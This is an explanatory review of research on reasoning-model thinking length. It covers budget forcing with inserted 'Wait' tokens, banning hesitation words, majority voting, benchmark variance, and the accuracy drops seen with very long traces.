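# Making reasoning models think longer, and stopping them early by confidence: what the evidence shows

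## How reasoning models use thinking tokens and how their accuracy is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made such models popular in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a published training recipe. The chain of thought is usually called "thinking", but Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against expecting these models to reason literally as people do.

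The chain of thought often runs to thousands of words, which cost money and take time to generate. Some researchers make the model think longer in the hope of a better answer. Others look for signs that the model is already confident, and use them to stop the chain early or to decide which of several chains to trust.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At 0.6 or 1, common values for reasoning models, two runs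 on the same question produce different text.

Suppose a user asks, "What is 17 × 24?" The software puts the question in a template that marks where the user's message ends, and a thinking block opens. The model writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 =". It might then assign a 97% probability to 408 as the next token and divide the rest among wrong answers such as 398 and 418. (These figures are invented, and many models write numbers digit by digit.) Researchers use probabilities like these to compute many confidence signals, which are numbers they use to guess whether a model is right.

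After the software picks 408, several continuations are plausible, including "Let me check" and the end-of-thinking token, a special symbol that closes the thinking block. If the check comes first, the model calculates 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, adds them to get 408 again, and then produces the end-of-thinking token. The text between the question and that token is the reasoning trace. The model then writes its final answer, 408, and only that answer is graded.

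A reasoning model predicts the end-of-thinking token as it predicts any other token, and training shapes that prediction only indirectly. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with rewards for correct final answers and for correct use of the tags around the thinking. The content between the tags was neither rewarded nor penalized. The thinking traces grew longer as training went on.

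Anyone running the model can also insert the token themselves. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a thinking budget that does this. When the trace reaches a limit set by the user, the software adds a sentence about limited time and closes the thinking block, and the model answers from whatever it has worked out so far. Qwen's developers did not explicitly train the model to answer from partial reasoning, but the ability appeared once it had learned to answer both with and without thinking.

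Models sometimes never produce the token that ends their thinking. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter Qwen models that kept thinking indefinitely on a non-trivial share of prompts, until the testers capped thinking at 32,000 tokens. But a cap that is too low can reduce accuracy. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), when thinking and answer had to share 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B got 18.0% of easy arithmetic word problems right with thinking on and 87.5% with it off. Nearly all the thinking responses (98.6%) had hit the limit. With 2,048 tokens available, the two modes were equally accurate, using an average of 744 tokens with thinking and 153 without. Comparing methods without accounting for the token limit can therefore make the limit's effect look like a difference between the methods.

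### Three meanings of "thinking longer"

A model may write a long trace on its own, typically because the question is hard. It may also do so because the user chose a high effort setting, which the model learned to follow in training. Raschka counts five or six such settings in the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026. Software can also force the model past its stopping point by blocking the end-of-thinking token and appending a word such as "Wait". *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method as one half of a technique it calls budget forcing.

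Most of the data on length and accuracy come from traces that the model ended by itself, and in these data long traces tend to go with wrong answers. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, ran two 1.5-billion-parameter models on competition mathematics and found that wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. Hard questions lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers, so this difference does not show that the extra thinking caused the errors. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, found that on tasks with graded difficulty, token use rose and accuracy fell as the problems got harder.

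A correlation between trace length and accuracy doesn't show how cutting traces short would affect accuracy. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each of 50 easy questions and gets 95% right, and uses 8,000 tokens on each of 50 hard questions and gets 40% right. Length and accuracy are then strongly negatively correlated across the 100 questions. But cutting the hard traces to 1,000 tokens might lower their accuracy to 10% or leave it at 40%, and we couldn't tell which from the original results.

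A model that uses more tokens than another isn't necessarily more accurate. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, Balachandran and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

Comparing several traces of the same question partly solves this problem. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) drew 16 traces per question from each of ten models and subtracted the question's average from each trace's length and correctness to remove the effect of difficulty. For most of the models, shorter traces were still correct more often. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds this pattern mainly in questions that a model solves some of the time. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), unusually long traces predict failure for DeepSeek-R1 but hardly at all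 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

Even within one question, a clear correlation between trace length and accuracy doesn't establish what changing the length would do. A trace may be long because the model made an early mistake, in which case stopping sooner wouldn't correct it. Forced thinking continues from a point where the model would have answered, a state that ordinary long traces don't pass through. Changing the effort setting can alter the trace from its first token. Learning what either intervention does requires setting the length and measuring the result.

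### Pass@1 and majority voting

The standard measure of accuracy is pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt. Since one attempt at a question is a matter of luck, careful testers make k attempts and average them:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here pᵢ is 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the benchmark score is the mean over all questions. DeepSeek-AI used 64 attempts per question for AIME.

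In majority voting, the model produces several independent traces and the system returns the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, which is also called self-consistency. Voting can improve accuracy considerably. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with single attempts and 86.7% with voting.

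The binomial distribution shows where the gain comes from. Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. Five attempts produce a correct majority if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

So the vote is right 68% of the time, against 60% for one attempt. With 25 attempts the figure is 85%, and with 101 it is about 98%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a proof.

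Voting lowers accuracy if each attempt is right with probability 0.4 and all the wrong attempts again give the same answer. The same calculation then gives an accuracy of 32% for five attempts, 15% for 25 and about 2% for 101.

A model that is right on 40% of its attempts loses the vote when its wrong attempts all give the same answer. If they instead scatter evenly over six answers, each wrong answer turns up 10% of the time, and 25 attempts yield about ten votes for the right answer and two or three for each wrong one, so the vote nearly always succeeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about scattered errors, but its statement that accuracy improves monotonically with the number of samples is too strong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the vote converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Accuracy over a whole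 benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct, and it can decline before it reaches that level.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off, leaving the weights unchanged, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Thinking raised it in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 14% to 26% on AIME and from 65% to 77% on a multiple-choice science test, where each question has only three wrong options. But thinking also made the models more accurate, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the attempts succeeded fell from 37% to 14% on average. Matching wrong answers could therefore outvote the right one on far fewer questions.

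A rise in average accuracy can hide losses on individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small non-reasoning model, vote over 64 samples on the same science test. Average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, but expected accuracy fell on 56.6% of the questions. The average still rose because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses. Voting is less likely to help a model that is right only a third of the time, and stronger models should see smaller losses.

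### The benchmarks that recur

Almost every study of thinking length uses the same few test sets. The last column gives the standard error of the accuracy from one run, for a model that gets half the questions right.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | One question, in points | Standard error at 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
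| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics of varying difficulty | 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| AIME | US high-school contest; answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 30 per year | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| HMMT | Harvard–MIT tournament for high-school students, usually harder than AIME | 33 (February 2026) | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level multiple choice in biology, chemistry and physics | 198 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems, sorted by date | Varies with the dates chosen | – | – |
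| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a popular misconception | 817 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The dates matter because a model's training data may include older problems. LiveCodeBench lets testers use only recent problems, and *MathArena* (2025) similarly tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. Its results confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks. However, each new contest contains few problems.

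### How much a score moves by chance

The standard error in the table is √(p(1 − p)/n), for accuracy p on n questions. With p = 0.5 and n = 30, it is 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. A model whose true accuracy is 50% will score below 41% or above 59% in roughly one run out of three.

That formula treats the 30 questions as a random draw from a large pool. If the questions stay fixed and only the model's sampling varies, the noise is somewhat smaller, because questions that the model always or never solves add none. On AIME 2024, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports standard deviations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points for averages over 16, 32 and 64 runs. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so these figures imply a standard deviation of about 6 or 7 points for a single run.

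In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each and reported that the scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Independent attempts at 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so 15 is more likely the gap between the best and worst runs. Their advice to average at least ten runs is still sound. They also found that AIME scores shifted by up to 8 points when they ran the same model on different hardware.

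Accuracy scores can vary by several points by chance even when each is averaged over several runs. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three evaluations of the same unchanged model, Qwen3-1.7B, each averaged over eight runs and differing only in the random seed. The scores were 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9 on AIME 2024, and 21.7, 20.4 and 27.1 on HMMT 2025. If the last two HMMT scores were presented as "before" and "after" results, the difference of almost 7 points would look like an improvement even though the model had not changed.

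Running a model more times on the same questions does not make up for having too few questions. A model that always solves the same 15 AIME problems and always fails the other 15 scores exactly 50% every time, but might score 40% or 60% on next year's exam. Testing two methods on the same questions removes much of the uncertainty that the choice of questions adds to the comparison, but the result holds only for those questions.

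## Adding "Wait" to make a model keep thinking

Forcing a model past its stopping point takes only a few lines of code. Theia Vogel wrote a script that replaced the end-of-thinking token of DeepSeek-R1 models with "Wait, but", "So" or "Hmm". Willison (2025) described it on 22 January and noted that replacing the token every time could make the model think forever. Later that month Muennighoff and colleagues published the s1 paper, in which they measured how budget forcing affects accuracy.

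### The s1 recipe

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions, more than half of them from one collection of mathematics problems. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each. To cut the pool to 1,000, the researchers removed badly formatted items and questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, then sampled from the remaining 24,496 to cover 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. They did not require correct answers because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Their grader marked only 53.6% of the final 1,000 answers correct.

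Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. The chat model had solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, and the new model, s1-32B, solved 15 without budget forcing.

Budget forcing acts while the model is writing its trace:

1. The software counts the tokens in the trace.
2. If the count reaches a maximum, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model answers from whatever it has worked out.
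3. If the model produces the end-of-thinking token earlier than the user wants, the software discards the token and appends "Wait" to the trace.
4. The model continues from "Wait" until it produces the token again. The software can then repeat the substitution or let the trace end.

In the paper's example, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model counted two and was about to stop. After the software inserted "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and got three.

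Adding "Wait" changes the text from which the model predicts its next token, but it adds no information about the answer and leaves the model's weights the same. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025) point out in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* that, in a later version of the s1 training data, words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" come just before a revision of the previous step. A model trained on such traces is therefore likely to follow "Wait" with a re-check.

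### Two more questions out of thirty

With "Wait" inserted twice, the accuracy of s1-32B on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% (15 correct answers) to 53.3% (16). With more insertions, it reached 56.7% (17), and it had leveled off by the sixth.

These scores come from single runs at temperature zero. Suppose adding "Wait" corrected two wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. If each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, both would improve a quarter of the time. The result is compatible with a real gain of several points and with no gain.

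The other two benchmarks have more questions but show smaller changes. The full method raised GPQA-Diamond from 56.6% to 59.6% and MATH-500 from 92.6% to 93.0%. Part of the gain came from capping reasoning at about 30,000 tokens, which forces an answer from traces stuck in a loop. The cap alone raised the scores to 57.6% and 93.0%. Inserting "Wait" twice then added four correct answers out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond and none on MATH-500.

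Budget forcing controlled length better than the alternatives Muennighoff and colleagues tried. Stating a token limit in the prompt failed because the model could not count its tokens reliably, and only 40% of runs stayed within the limit. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote many short steps or a few long ones and used about the same number of tokens either way. None of the alternatives got above 40% on AIME 2024.

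The s1 paper also reports that majority voting over as many as 64 attempts by the original chat model did not match s1-32B. Muennighoff and colleagues take this as evidence for long traces over parallel ones. But only s1-32B had been fine-tuned, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether adding "Wait" is a better use of tokens than voting.

### Cutting traces short produces most of the curve

The best-known figure in the s1 paper shows accuracy climbing as the number of thinking tokens grows. To summarize such curves, Muennighoff and colleagues defined a scaling score, the average slope over all pairs of tested lengths:

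scaling = average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a), over all pairs with b > a

Here f(a) is the accuracy at an average length of a tokens. The score does not distinguish between lengths below the model's natural stopping point and lengths above it. Suppose a model scores 50% when it stops by itself after 6,000 tokens and 10% when the software cuts it off at 1,000. The slope is then 8 percentage points per thousand tokens, even though no "Wait" was added in either case.

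Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested shortening and extending the thinking separately on AIME 2024, using s1 and four other models. Two of the five, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had no training on long reasoning traces. Wu first imposed progressively shorter limits, leaving out a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 because it did not follow the instruction to stop. Accuracy rose with length in all four remaining models, including the two without reasoning training, because the lower limits forced premature answers.

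Shortening the output hurt some models more than others. The two Qwen chat models began to get fewer answers right when the limit was about 100 tokens below what they would have written without it. On some problems, s1 still answered correctly with a third of its usual output. Wu's explanation is that long traces often reach the right answer early and then go over it again.

Adding "Wait" changed s1's accuracy much less than cutting its thinking short did. A short enough limit takes accuracy down to zero, and without a limit the model reaches 50% by itself. "Wait" accounts for at most the 6.7 points above that. Wu followed individual answers in the published s1 outputs, which include up to seven insertions, and found that even this gain was unstable. Accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. In one case, a second insertion led the model to solve a problem it had missed after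 the first, but also to miss one it had solved. Anyone using the method on new problems could not know which insertion to stop at.

For the other four models, Wu added "Wait" twice and averaged three runs (two for DeepSeek-V3). The distilled R1 model stayed at 77.8%, and each insertion left 98% to 99% of its answers unchanged. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rose from 15.6% to 18.9% (14 to 17 correct answers in 90 attempts), and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gained two correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 gained one correct answer in 60 attempts. After the second "Wait", 87% of DeepSeek-V3's responses repeated the previous one word for word, often after an opening like "Let's re-check this".

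Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that a higher temperature or a penalty on repeated tokens might help with loops. Wu tried both. A temperature near 2 made verbatim repetition rarer but cut the initial accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 15.6% to 1.7%. The penalty did little because the models repeated whole solutions.

Wu's lengthening test differed slightly from the s1 procedure. For the four added models, Wu appended "Wait" to a response and sent the whole conversation back, so a chat model was revising a solution it had already written in full. That may make repetition more likely than inserting "Wait" inside an unfinished thinking block. The s1 outputs also oscillated, even though they don't have this problem.

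Tarunokusumo and Cunha's experiment on a much smaller model shows the same pattern, although they interpret it more favorably. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and divided its thinking into steps of at most 256 tokens, with "Wait" between them. Accuracy rose from 32% with one step to 53% with eight. After they fine-tuned the model on 525 of the s1 examples, it rose from 32% to 62%. At every number of steps, both models did worse than when they answered without step limits. Without the limits, the original model scored 58%, using 508 tokens on average, and the fine-tuned one scored 67%. In the fine-tuned model, three quarters of the responses hit the token limit even with one step, so the apparent gain from longer thinking came in large part from making up for those cuts.

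Only a third version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded brevity, ended slightly higher with forcing (67% at 16 steps) than without it (65%).

### Other models and other words

In a 2026 ICLR blog post, *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul asked whether budget forcing works on other model families and on models without reasoning training, and whether other keywords can replace "Wait". They found that it helps in some cases but not in others. The evidence from Wu and from Tarunokusumo and Cunha is discouraging for models without reasoning training. The large chat models gained a few extra answers in 90 attempts, and the small model did worse with budget forcing than with normal answering.

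The most careful figures for reasoning models come from Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*. They tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with up to three insertions and a limit of 9,216 thinking tokens. They drew 64 samples per AIME problem, so the standard error from sampling is below one percentage point. The table gives accuracy in percent without insertions and with "Wait". GSM8K here is a corrected version with 1,209 questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of logic and common-sense tasks.

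| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 → 80.1 | 88.8 → 91.7 | 78.4 → 84.9 |
| MATH-500 | 79.9 → 81.2 | 89.4 → 92.2 | 79.6 → 86.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 45.7 → 47.6 | 71.1 → 73.9 | 79.7 → 82.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.9 → 23.9 | 46.1 → 47.2 | 35.7 → 38.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 → 23.5 | 36.4 → 36.8 | 29.3 → 30.3 |

Adding "Wait" helps these models, the Llama-based one most, and the gains are clearest on the easier tests. On AIME, the benchmark that made the method famous, only the Llama model's 2.7-point gain on the 2024 problems stands out from the sampling noise. The token limit may partly explain this. In a companion test with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the smallest model's AIME responses averaged around 8,000 tokens, so many traces had almost no room left for a continuation. Its GSM8K responses averaged roughly 1,000 tokens.

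The size of the gain, and even its direction, depends on how the tester grades the answers. Ringel and colleagues first used a script that looks for the final answer in a required box. When the script found none, they had a second language model compare the response with the correct answer. With the script alone, inserting "Wait" three times lowered the smallest model's GSM8K accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9%, because the extra thinking made the model less likely to put its answer in the box. With the second grader added, accuracy on the same responses rose from 78.1% to 80.1%.

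As for the choice of word, Muennighoff and colleagues compared four ways of refusing the end-of-thinking token twice:

| What follows the blocked token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

"Wait" beat "Hmm" by one AIME problem. Blocking the end-of-thinking token without adding a word lowered the number of correct answers by 14 on MATH-500 and by five on GPQA-Diamond, so some cue seems to be necessary. Ringel and colleagues also found that "Hmm" and "Wait" performed similarly, and usually better than "Alternatively". They also tried an explicit instruction, "Critique your previous step and try again", which mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it slightly. If the cue worked through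 its meaning, the instruction should have done at least as well as "Hmm".

They then added a new token to the vocabulary to insert instead of a word. It started with the numerical representation of "Wait", and they used reinforcement learning to adjust only that representation, rewarding correct answers in the right format. With this token, the Llama-based model reached 93.8% on GSM8K, against 84.9% with "Wait" and 78.4% with no insertion. The learned token did not reliably help where "Wait" had not helped, including on AIME for the two Qwen-based models. Part of its apparent advantage again came from formatting. For the smallest model on GSM8K, the gain over no insertion was almost 15 points when graded by the script alone, but fewer than six under the fuller grading.

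Muennighoff and colleagues had wondered whether forced continuation would work better on a model trained by reinforcement learning, since s1-32B had only learned to imitate reasoning traces. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers deleted the model's final answer and end-of-thinking token, appended "Wait" and let it continue. The model used more tokens, but its accuracy did not start rising with length again. Because this model had learned to finish within a fixed budget, it is a hard case for forced continuation, and the result doesn't show how models trained without a budget would respond.

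Adding "Wait" lowers accuracy on some models. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions and, after further fine-tuning, tended to stop too soon. Appending "Wait" whenever a response ended before 1,024 tokens or lacked a boxed answer recovered 41% of the model's extra loss in one condition and 6.5% in another. The same rule lowered the accuracy of the undamaged comparison models by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and in one case by 9.3. Accuracy can also decline after repeated insertions, even when the early ones help. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a dip at eight insertions, in a test that rotated through "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" to prevent loops.

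### Banning the word

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did the opposite in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, stops the model from writing "Wait", "Hmm" and similar words at any point in the trace.

To build the list, they ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen group, 32 times on AIME 2025 and took the most frequent words where its reasoning seemed to change direction. Besides words of hesitation, the list includes "but", "however", "check", "verify", "again", "now" and "any". For each model, they then searched the vocabulary for every token containing one of these words and removed unsuitable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" (for "oh"). During generation, the software sets the scores of the tokens left on the list to a large negative number, so the model has practically no chance of choosing them and takes the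 next most probable token instead.

The table gives the results on three mathematics contests, averaged over five runs. AMC 2023 is an easier contest than AIME.

| Model | Test | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with NoWait | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3 | 95.5 | −30% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 71.3 | −16% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 68.0 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0 | 96.0 | −28% |
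| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 69.3 | −26% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3 | 62.7 | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5 | 96.7 | −13% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3 | 83.3 | −16% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 64.4 | −14% |

The savings are consistent, though smaller on text than the 27% to 51% reported in the paper's abstract, a range that includes image and video tests. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. If a single AIME run varies by 6 or 7 points, an average of five runs still varies by about 3, and none of the six AIME changes is large enough to count as a gain or a loss. Wang and colleagues also scored any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong. Shorter traces are less likely to reach that limit, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding it.

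The ban did more harm on questions about images, lowering accuracy in all eight comparisons by 0.1 to 7.3 points. The largest loss was on the EMMA-mini test, where Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking dropped from 34.8% to 27.5% while using 60% fewer tokens. Accuracy also fell slightly on GPQA-Diamond. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that banning all such words can disrupt the model's reasoning.

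In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) repeated the experiment on two distilled R1 models with a longer list of banned words, and added a control that banned random words instead. For the 7-billion-parameter model, banning the hesitation words raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 63.7% to 66.0% and lowered it on GSM8K from 91.2% to 89.5%. Banning random words gave 61.5% and 88.8%. So part of the damage from a ban comes from removing any words at all, and the hesitation words were less useful than random ones. The ban hurt the 1.5-billion-parameter model more, lowering its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.1% to 10.1%.

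However, Yu and colleagues allowed only 4,096 tokens per response. The larger model scored 21.6% on AIME 2024 in their normal condition, but 46.1% when Ringel and colleagues tested it with a limit more than twice as high. Such a tight limit gives anything that shortens a trace an advantage it would not have in normal use.

A narrower ban may be safer. *CALM* (2026) describes a pilot test in which the software elicited trial answers from the model's unfinished reasoning and began suppressing such words only after consecutive answers agreed. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, a distilled R1 model then used 19.9% fewer tokens after suppression began, at similar accuracy.

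### What the word contributes

Adding "Wait" sometimes raises accuracy a little, and banning it often doesn't lower accuracy. These results could both be true if the word is one of several ways a model starts checking its work. In a solution Wang and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B still identified and discarded a false root of an equation under the ban. Yu and colleagues also saw models verify and revise their work without the banned words. Another difference is that forced continuation adds a re-check where the model would have stopped, while NoWait removes words throughout the trace, including ones that started a third or fourth check of a settled step.

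Models mostly learn to write "wait" by imitation, and they can become good at mathematics without it. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training stages of open models. They examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that did not already use "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 cases the word remained almost absent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B got 91.4% right and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that learned from written reasoning traces picked up the word.

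In models that do use "wait", the word can still indicate an error. Kou and colleagues gave models correct solution steps, and the same steps with one arithmetic error inserted, then checked whether "wait" or a similar word appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, these words distinguished wrong steps from right ones better in OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, although the model also used them more readily in general.

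How useful a "wait" is may depend on where it appears in the trace. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses that come before the model's probability for its answer jumps from those that come after. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new consideration, while after it the model is mostly double-checking or restating a solution it already has. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) examines a single trace token by token, in which two early "Wait"s led to useful corrections but the twelfth led to about 700 wasted tokens on a step the model had already confirmed. Forced continuation always inserts the word at the end of a trace, where the model is most likely to double-check or restate a solution it already has.

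When software inserts "Wait", the model also lacks the internal state that would have led it to write the word itself. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found features in a model's internal state, just before the word, that make it more or less probable. When they altered these features, the reasoning that followed changed too. The model might start again from the beginning, recall a fact, express doubt or double-check. The absence of that preceding state may be one reason why so many of the continuations Wu examined just repeated the earlier solution.

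## Why accuracy can fall as a reasoning trace gets longer

Most tests of forced continuation stop after a few insertions of "Wait". In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) kept inserting it until the traces averaged about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy first rose, then fell well below its starting point. They attribute both the rise and the fall to a growing spread in the model's answers. This explanation fits the curve, but their data do not establish it.

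### Stretching traces far beyond their natural length

Ghosal and colleagues tested three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the same ones Ringel and colleagues used, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They controlled the length of the reasoning trace in two main ways. In the first, they inserted "Wait" a set number of times and then let the model stop by itself. In the second, they inserted "Wait" as often as needed to reach an exact length, between 256 and 16,384 tokens, and ended the thinking there.

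The table gives their figures for the smallest model under the first method. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and grows as the probability spreads across more answers.

| Benchmark | Average thinking tokens | Accuracy (%) | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 385 (no insertion) | 82.2 | 0.23 |
| GSM8K | 1,100 | 87.3 | – |
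| GSM8K | 6,136 | – | 2.79 |
| GSM8K | 15,980 | 70.3 | – |
| MATH-500 | 2,657 (no insertion) | 83.2 | 0.02 |
| MATH-500 | 4,983 | about 84.7 | 0.12 |
| MATH-500 | 16,109 | 78.3 | 3.0 |

GSM8K has more than 1,300 questions, so neither the 5-point rise nor the 17-point fall is likely to be chance. The other two models also improved at first and then got worse on all three benchmarks. But the lengths are extreme, and the lowest GSM8K score comes from traces more than forty times as long as the model would have written by itself. On MATH-500, traces six times the natural length lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

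One published example asks for the profit on a house that cost $80,000 and needed $50,000 in repairs. The repairs raised its value by 150%. When the model stopped on its own, it gave the right answer, $70,000. It still gave that answer after about 5,000 tokens of forced thinking, but after 12,000 it answered with a loss of $10,000.

The second method lowers accuracy more, and overthinking doesn't explain all of the drop. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model correctly simplified √242 to 11√2. With 2,048 tokens, it answered 2. Its trace breaks off after "242 = 2 *", apparently because the budget ran out while it was factoring 242 again. Stopping at an exact token count can interrupt a calculation that was going well. In one comparison at 16,000 tokens, this method scored about 25 points lower than the first.

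### The variance explanation

Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve with a simple model in which every possible answer is a point on a line. The language model's answers follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around one point, and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve around the correct point. If d is the distance between the two centers and S is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is:

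expected reward = 1/√(2πS) × exp(−d²/(2S))

The second factor is a penalty for aiming at the wrong place, and it weakens as S grows, because a wider spread of answers reaches the region where the reward is high. The first factor shrinks as S grows, because more of the answers land far away from that region. With the centers 2 units apart, the two effects combine as follows:

| Summed variance S | First factor | Second factor | Expected reward |
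|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.135 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.607 | 0.121 |
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.882 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.980 | 0.039 |

The reward peaks when S equals d², here 4. If the centers coincide, d is zero and any extra spread lowers the reward.

In this account, each "Wait" widens the spread of answers without moving its center. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains an "illusion", because the model has become more random, not better at reasoning. But the gain on the benchmark is real. A model that answers 87 of 100 questions correctly is more useful than one that answers 82, whatever the cause. "Illusion" would make more sense if it meant that the model's most common answer had not improved, so that majority voting would gain nothing from the extra thinking. Researchers could test whether that answer improves by sampling many answers before and after each "Wait"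 and comparing the majority votes.

The toy model also doesn't show that spread is the cause, because a moving center produces the same kind of curve. If S stays at 1 while the distance between the centers goes from 2 to 1 and then to 3, the expected reward rises from 0.054 to 0.242 and then falls to 0.004. These distances could represent a reasoning model that first corrects a mistake and then makes a worse one as it keeps reasoning.

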